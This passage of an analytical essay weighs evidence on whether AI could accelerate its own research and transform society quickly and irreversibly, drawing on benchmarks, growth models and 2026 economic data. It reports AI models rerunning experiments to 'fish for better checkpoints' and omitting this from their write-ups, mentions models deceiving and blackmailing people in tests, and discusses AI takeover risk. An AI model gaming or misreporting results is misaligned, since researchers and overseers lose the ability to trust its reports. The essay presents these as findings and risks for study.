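Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model compare 540 of the submissions with published research. Most used standard recipes or combined known methods, and none contained a component that was new in kind. The human experts' submissions didn't contain one either.

The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. The tasks had a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts were never tested without the scoring method, so they might have done worse too.

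Owen and Bye's test is closer to Good's idea of machines that design better machines. They chose a method called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its own past mistakes, and tested how much of its improvement two models could achieve without ever having seen the paper on it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

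Both models also exaggerated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its own working that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. Such exaggeration would slow a feedback loop, because an AI researcher that builds on false results wastes experiments, and people would have to spend time checking everything.

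Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results are weak evidence of whether they can invent a method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO from memory, but it still didn't match the original, so models evidently still struggle to carry out a known idea too. However, SDPO is only one method, and a good one. Most human researchers given the same task would presumably fail to invent anything as useful.

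Kirgis and colleagues gave the agent the research questions from two unpublished papers, so it couldn't look up the answers, and had the researchers who wrote the papers grade its work. The agent did all the engineering without help. But it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, and within ten hours it had given up its most ambitious aims. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the human graders later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach, and it finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

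The graders rejected both papers, but two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review has problems too. When the organisers of NeurIPS, the conference in question, had two committees judge the same submissions, they found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. AI-written papers have passed blind review elsewhere, but developers can submit many and report only the successes.

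The age of the models can't fully explain the difference between the studies. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the other two, but Kirgis and colleagues' agent ran on Opus 4.8, which Jaffe and Sherburn also tested. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84, so a model that was nearly as good as the best experts at choosing experiments for a set problem still wrote papers that experts thought poor. Much of the difference must come from the parts of research that TasteVal leaves out, such as deciding what would count as an answer and when to start again.

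Other tests suggest that models are weaker at choosing problems. Anthropic asked experienced researchers which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, for 92 pairs of proposals. Fable 5 agreed with their verdicts 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from research published up to 2025, and found that the proposals fell well short of matching what researchers published in 2026. That test penalises an AI for a good idea that no person had, so it measures resemblance to human researchers better than it measures quality.

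### What the results do to the forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two existing models to show how much the results depend on it. In the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that better research judgement alone would be enough for an accelerating feedback loop rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better judgement makes each experiment more productive, an effect the 9% estimate leaves out. On TasteVal, a gain of about 4.6 points on the Epoch index doubles the multiplier, or 15% per point, which is almost exactly the rate required for the loop. If AI ran all the research, progress would then sustain its own acceleration for most plausible values of the other numbers. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would sustain its acceleration only under favourable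 assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

Jaffe and Sherburn rightly call these "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculations assume that skill in real research, where experiments may use thousands of chips, grows at the same rate as skill on small tasks with quick, clear scores. The first calculation also assumes that the ability to choose problems improves just as quickly.

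*An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives a reason to doubt that the acceleration would continue. It notes that AI agents have improved training code through changes such as adjusting the settings of a standard algorithm. An agent that is very good at finding easy improvements will speed up research only until it runs out of them. The article also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on AI solving the easiest open problems. Astra has since made progress on long-standing ones, though, so AI may not stay limited to easy problems in AI research either.

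### The companies' own figures

AI companies know much more about this than outsiders, and they have published some figures. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's staff estimated that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them roughly four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4-fold to twofold gains.

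None of these figures measures research progress. Eight times as much code may contain far fewer than eight times as many useful ideas, especially if AI writes longer programs than people do. People's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, and a fourfold gain in coding speeds up a project by much less if the project then has to wait for experiments. OpenAI's 100-fold increase measures only how much computing it uses.

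Some claims are more specific but hard to check. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety document for the release doesn't mention this.

Clark is fairly cautious about the evidence, even though his company has as much reason as any to advertise its progress. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), he wrote that most people he meets at the leading laboratories now code entirely through AI. But in a reply to a reader of Import AI, he conceded that there was little evidence of AI producing "big paradigm-shifting insights".

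*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November review of public models, concludes that measurement may be getting harder just as it becomes more important.

### Whether human level is the threshold

The growth model requires only AI that is good at improving AI, not human-level intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" abilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which are useful elsewhere in the economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on the narrow abilities. Software could improve at an accelerating rate while the broad abilities improved no faster than before, perhaps because training data for them was scarce.

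Conversely, a company could build a system that met every definition of AGI, use it for AI research and find that r was 0.8. Research would probably speed up at first, because copies of the system are cheaper than people and can run around the clock. Progress would then slow down again, so AI++ would not soon follow Chalmers's AI.

AI research itself does have something like a threshold at full automation. Suppose research consists of ten equally long tasks, which people have to do one after another. If AI makes nine of them instantaneous, research goes only ten times as fast, because people still do the tenth. Once AI can do the tenth as well, that limit disappears. Automating the last tasks therefore speeds up research much more than automating the first. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current AI automates each on a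 scale from 0 to 5, which could show how many are left.

The same arithmetic applies to the software that AI improves. If two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until somebody improves the other process.

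Outsiders would struggle to tell a temporary speed-up in AI research from the start of sustained acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies currently publish almost nothing about what they spend on running AI for research, so even the most careful estimates rely on guesses about it.

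## Whether society would change quickly and irreversibly

Even if AI research kept accelerating, life outside the AI companies might change slowly. Companies would still have to turn better models into products, and customers would have to reorganise their work around those products. In Kurzweil's definition of the singularity, fast technological change transforms human life irreversibly, so predicting it requires separate arguments for the speed and the irreversibility.

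### How fast "rapid" is

Economists who discuss rapid change usually mean economic growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defined "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. His *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* notes that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, and so doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30% it would double in under three years and be nearly 14 times as large after a decade, compared with 1.3 times at 3%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same 30% figure but measures growth from the highest output of any earlier year, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

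Amodei's best-known forecast is that AI would let biologists make the progress of "the next 50-100 years" in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal rate, in a passage quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*. He was open to fitting 1,000 years of progress into 5 to 10, but very sceptical about fitting 100 years into one. He was more modest about economic growth. His "dream scenario" for developing countries was 20% a year, which would be extraordinary but still fall short of Davidson's threshold.

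Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much slower pace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

These forecasts could all be right. Biologists might make discoveries ten times as fast while hospitals took twenty years to adopt them and the world economy grew by 4% a year. An industry that makes up 1% of the economy and grows tenfold in a decade adds less than one percentage point a year to overall growth.

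A forecast of rapid change can also place that change decades away. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". Yet Erdil thought AI able to do all remote jobs was about 40 years away, according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*.

### The case for explosive growth

Davidson begins with the last 10,000 years, during which economic growth sped up enormously. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output. The loop weakened once people began to have fewer children as they got richer. If AI can do people's work, a growing economy can again produce more workers, this time by building chips and robots.

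Whether growth then accelerates depends on how much more an economy produces when it doubles its workers and machines. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity about 1.25-fold, because ideas get harder to find. If doubling machines and AI workers raised output at least 1.6-fold with the same ideas, better ideas would bring the total increase to at least twofold (1.6 × 1.25 = 2). Above that level, every doubling of inputs more than doubles output and leaves proportionately more to invest, so growth speeds up. Economists usually expect doubling workers and machines to roughly double output, so this condition looks easy to meet.

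The harder condition to meet is that AI can do nearly all the work people do. Understanding AI points out that most jobs require physical action, so AI that automated only remote work would raise output a good deal but probably wouldn't cause explosive growth on its own.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument needs no new ideas, only cheap AI workers. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if

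c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost of the computing that does one worker's job and s is the share of its income that the economy saves and invests. They took a common estimate of the human brain's computing power, 10^15 operations a second, and the chip prices of 2023, and got a cost of about $15,000. The economy would then have to save 20% of its income, which many countries do. But some estimates of the brain's power are ten times higher. At $150,000 per worker, the economy would have to save everything it earned.

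Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, so that tenfold difference means a wait of roughly eight years. The calculation also leaves out robots, which is a bigger gap. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot that does a job such as spot welding.

Their third argument allows for tasks that AI can't do. Suppose an economy consists of many necessary tasks, and AI does some of them at almost no cost. People then move to the rest. If a tenth of the tasks still need people, ten times as many people can work on each. Output rises further because the automated products have become abundant, by an amount that depends on how well they can make up for the scarce ones. Under a middling assumption about this, output is proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of tasks left to people, so automating 90% of tasks raises output 100-fold.

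In this model, automating the last tasks matters far more than automating the first. The table shows yearly growth if AI takes over one or five percentage points of tasks a year.

| Share of tasks left to people | Rise in output | Growth at 1 point a year | Growth at 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls from 100% to 90% | 1.23 times | 2% | 11% |
| falls from 50% to 40% | 1.56 times | 5% | 25% |
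| falls from 20% to 10% | 4 times | 15% | 100% |

An economy on its way to explosive growth might therefore look ordinary for decades. But the model assumes that AI can do unlimited work on automated tasks, which is an exaggeration. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-level AI workers, a small fraction of the human workforce. Their result also depends on how easily other products can replace what people produce in the tasks AI can't do. If people still do a quarter of tasks and other products are poor substitutes for their output, total output rises only eightfold, and that rise must happen within eight years for growth to average 30% a year.

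They consider several other ways in which explosive growth might fail to happen, and judge most of them individually unlikely to prevent it.

- Governments might restrict AI. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took both abroad, and the government gave up. Erdil and Besiroglu expect similar trouble with AI, because the gains from cheating would be so large and the cost of training a given model keeps falling.

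- Land or energy might run out. People have built on only about 1.5% of the habitable land and use roughly a thousandth of the energy that arrives from the sun, which leaves room for output to grow about 100-fold.

- Factories take time to build. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%, so explosive growth would require twice the fastest pace on record, but with AI to help.

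- AI might be too unreliable to work unsupervised. People would then have to stay in charge of many decisions, which in the model is the same as leaving those tasks unautomated.

- Automation might take a long time, perhaps because robots are hard to build. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest it could be.

The last of these seems stronger than they acknowledge. A 100-fold rise in output over 30 to 40 years is average growth of only 12% to 17% a year. Growth would exceed 30% a year if most of the rise came near the end, as in the table, but that requires AI to take over the hardest tasks about as steadily as the easy ones. Several moderate obstacles could also together prevent explosive growth, even if none could alone.

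### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist Nordhaus used "Singularity" for a point after which growth rises sharply as improvements in computing spread through the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he looked for signs of this acceleration in economic data. He thought the key question was how easily computing can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the "elasticity of substitution".

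Suppose the price of computing halves relative to other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, firms use 2.4 times as much computing for each unit of other inputs, and relative spending on it rises by 19%. As prices keep falling, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, which eventually grows almost as fast as computing does. If the elasticity is 0.8, firms use only 1.7 times as much, and relative spending falls by 13%. Something similar happened with food. Farmers became much more productive, but people did not want to eat proportionally more, so farming shrank to a small part of rich economies.

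Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which Nordhaus assumed an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth accelerated even though the rate of innovation never changed.

Nordhaus derived six testable predictions, including that productivity growth should speed up and that capital owners' share of income should climb towards 100%. Hanson reports that four of the six failed because the data moved in the opposite direction. Productivity growth was slowing, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this to mean not before 2100.

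Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way when he ran them, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because his data predate AI that could write programs or prove theorems. If the last tasks to be automated matter most, productivity would also show little sign of a singularity until late in the process. Nordhaus was testing for a gradual approach to the boundary, and an economy could cross it abruptly if a new kind of AI made computing a much better substitute for people.

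### Discovery and adoption

Amodei's forecast for biology depends on talent being scarce. He argues that a tiny number of researchers make most of the important discoveries, often several each, which suggests skill more than luck. Millions of skilled AI researchers should then make many more discoveries. This is partly persuasive, but successful scientists also get more money, better equipment and better students, so skill doesn't explain all of their repeated success.

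The case for rapid change is weakest on the time that experiments and trials take. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years or find an earlier sign they trust. Amodei suggests that life expectancy could double to 150, since it nearly doubled in the twentieth century. Even if somebody invented the necessary treatments in 2035, a patient who was 60 at the time would not turn 150 until 2125. Falling death rates would show sooner that the treatments were working, but human life would not be transformed until long after the discovery.

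Narayanan and Kapoor's view rests on this sort of delay, which they expect throughout the economy. American manufacturers, for example, could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had replaced the central steam engine with a motor on each machine and rebuilt their factories to suit.

AI could, however, shorten the delay that slowed earlier technologies, because an AI agent can help a firm rewrite its software and retrain its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it is weaker against the forecast that change will take decades, because some delays come from laws, contracts and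 people's habits, which no agent can change by itself.

Slow change can also be large. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting steady progress over the next few decades towards something very like AGI, which could replace people in much of their work. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that needed brains, and the post raises the question of what they would move to if machines replaced brains as well. If this reading is right, Narayanan and Amodei disagree more about how long the change would take than about how large it would be.

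### Three kinds of irreversible change

"Irreversible" can mean that nobody would choose to undo a change. People could give up electricity, but they won't. Most successful technologies are irreversible in this sense, so that alone is no particular reason for alarm. Some of these changes are ones that people regret. For example, a town built around cars may be stuck with them even if most of its residents would prefer trams. Knowledge is permanent in a stronger way, since "once a theorem is proven it stays proven", as djbinder (2026) writes of mathematics in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

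A more serious possibility is that people might want to change course but be unable to, because AI systems resist or because nothing works without them. Amodei thinks that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but that it is uncertain whether it would. He rejects the view that AI will simply do as it is told, since models have already deceived and blackmailed people in tests. He also rejects the view that training inevitably makes AI seek power, because tidy theories about how AI will behave have so often been wrong. He thinks models are unpredictable and that some of their odd behaviour will be persistent and destructive. For example, a model might conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. His argument supports treating a takeover as a real risk, but not predicting that it will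 happen.

People could also lose control without any AI resisting them. If a hospital stops training staff to do what its software does, managers can still switch the software off, but the hospital can then no longer treat its patients. This loss could take decades, so it is possible on Narayanan and Kapoor's slow timetable as well as Amodei's fast one.

Finally, AI might keep a particular government or group in power permanently. Dictatorships have often ended because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, officials stopped cooperating or a rival state won a war. Obedient AI soldiers and officials would remove the first two risks for a ruler, and a large enough lead over other countries might remove the third. Amodei lists a dictator or a rogue company among those who might use powerful AI in this way. But this has never happened, and saying that such rule would be permanent is a strong claim.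 Even Karnofsky's series *Most Important Century*, which argues that this century could be the most important ever, treats "lock-in" as one of the weak points in its argument.

| Argument | How fast the change would be | What would be irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | very fast | mostly things that nobody would want to undo |
| Ten times as many discoveries in biology | fast in one field, slower in people's lives | knowledge, and treatments that nobody would give up |
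| AI that pursues aims of its own | fast or slow | loss of the ability to steer |
| Growing dependence on AI | probably slow | loss of the ability to steer |
| A government or company that uses AI to seize power | fast or slow | who holds power |

Speed makes the other two kinds of irreversible change more likely, because people have less time to notice and correct a mistake. In the four years between two American presidential elections, an economy that grows by 3% a year becomes 13% larger. At 30% a year it would nearly triple, and voters would be judging decisions made for a very different country. But fast growth, such as China's, doesn't by itself show that people have lost control.

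### Evidence from 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of sudden acceleration. djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. That is over 60 times the earlier average rate. AI systems solved some alone, and people solved others with a lot of help from AI. Nobody can tell from the list how long the acceleration will last, because at the same pace the remaining problems would be solved in about a year, and they may be harder.

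*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on a single day in October. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. This is strong evidence that AI can speed up intellectual work considerably. However, mathematics has almost none of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect in other fields, because mathematicians need no laboratory or customers and a computer can check a proof.

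The mathematics hasn't changed daily life either. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), a computer scientist's account of the October release, mentions no direct practical uses. The release included a slightly faster version of the Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing, but Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He is confident that some practical value would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. That could take years, unless people leave the understanding and the applications to AI too.

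In programming, AI's gains shrank as work passed through later stages. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Testing, approval and deciding what to build probably became the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But a count of releases misses improvements in quality, and firms may need time to speed up the later stages. Downloads are also limited by how much software people want, which AI may not change.

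AI use at work has spread widely, but most employees who use it don't use it daily. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used it at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In December, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The Gallup and Census figures are compatible because one counts employees and the other counts businesses. If one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, only 10% of the firms use it, but that 10% employs 91% of the workers.

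A quarter of businesses were using AI within about four years of ChatGPT's release, which is quick compared with the adoption of electricity. This figure is a poor measure of how much those businesses have changed, because a firm counts as a user whether it uses AI to draft an occasional email or to run its accounts.

The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were hiring fewer people, not laying more off.

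They cautioned that AI may not explain all of this, since interest rates rose and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Something else probably caused at least the early part of the decline, which began in spring 2023, when AI agents could not yet do much office work unaided. The differences between industries are better evidence that AI played a part. In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the wider economy that share hardly changed. But software companies, which use a lot of AI, also hired unusually many people in 2021 and 2022. If that boom favoured beginners, its end would produce the same pattern.

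Official statistics may also be slow to show what people are doing instead. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* (2026) argues that standard data does not capture jobs that emerge from new technologies well. For example, someone whose job is to check an AI agent's contracts may be counted as an ordinary paralegal.

If AI is behind the fall in entry-level hiring, that fall matters for irreversibility as well as for speed. By 2040, today's juniors would have the experience to notice an AI system's mistakes, or to do the job if somebody switched the system off. Employers can end a hiring freeze in a month, but the people they then hire would need about fifteen years to gain the missing experience.

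### Observations that would separate the views

Total economic growth is a poor early test of which side is right, because both sides can expect it to look ordinary for years.

Software releases have lagged behind coding activity. If they catch up over the next two or three years, the delay was mostly due to adjustment, and other industries may speed up in the same way. If coding activity keeps rising and releases don't, the stages after coding are a lasting obstacle.

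Wages for work that AI can't do would show whether the economy is changing in the way Erdil and Besiroglu describe in their third argument. As AI makes other things abundant, the remaining human tasks become more valuable, so the pay of plumbers and nurses should rise quickly until robots can do their jobs. If AI use keeps spreading and their pay doesn't rise this way, either AI is automating less than it seems to be or too many displaced workers are competing for the same jobs, and employment data would help to show which.

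Explosive growth would require the stock of chips, robots and factories to grow about as fast as output. If that stock grew much faster than it did in China's best years, across a whole large economy and not only in data centres, that would be a much better sign of explosive growth than any benchmark score. So would a change from fail to pass in Nordhaus's tests, starting with productivity.

In biology, researchers could count both discoveries and the treatments that patients receive. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives, so his forecast has no fixed end date yet. Once it arrives, a growing number of promising drugs waiting for trials would support Narayanan and Kapoor, while a steep fall in deaths from several major diseases within ten years would support Amodei.

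Hospitals, banks and power companies could test their dependence on AI by switching it off for a day and seeing what their staff can still do. If the staff can do less each year, people are losing some of their ability to direct society, even if the economy is growing slowly. Anyone can see whether a government still leaves office when it loses an election, though no test can show that a government will last for ever.
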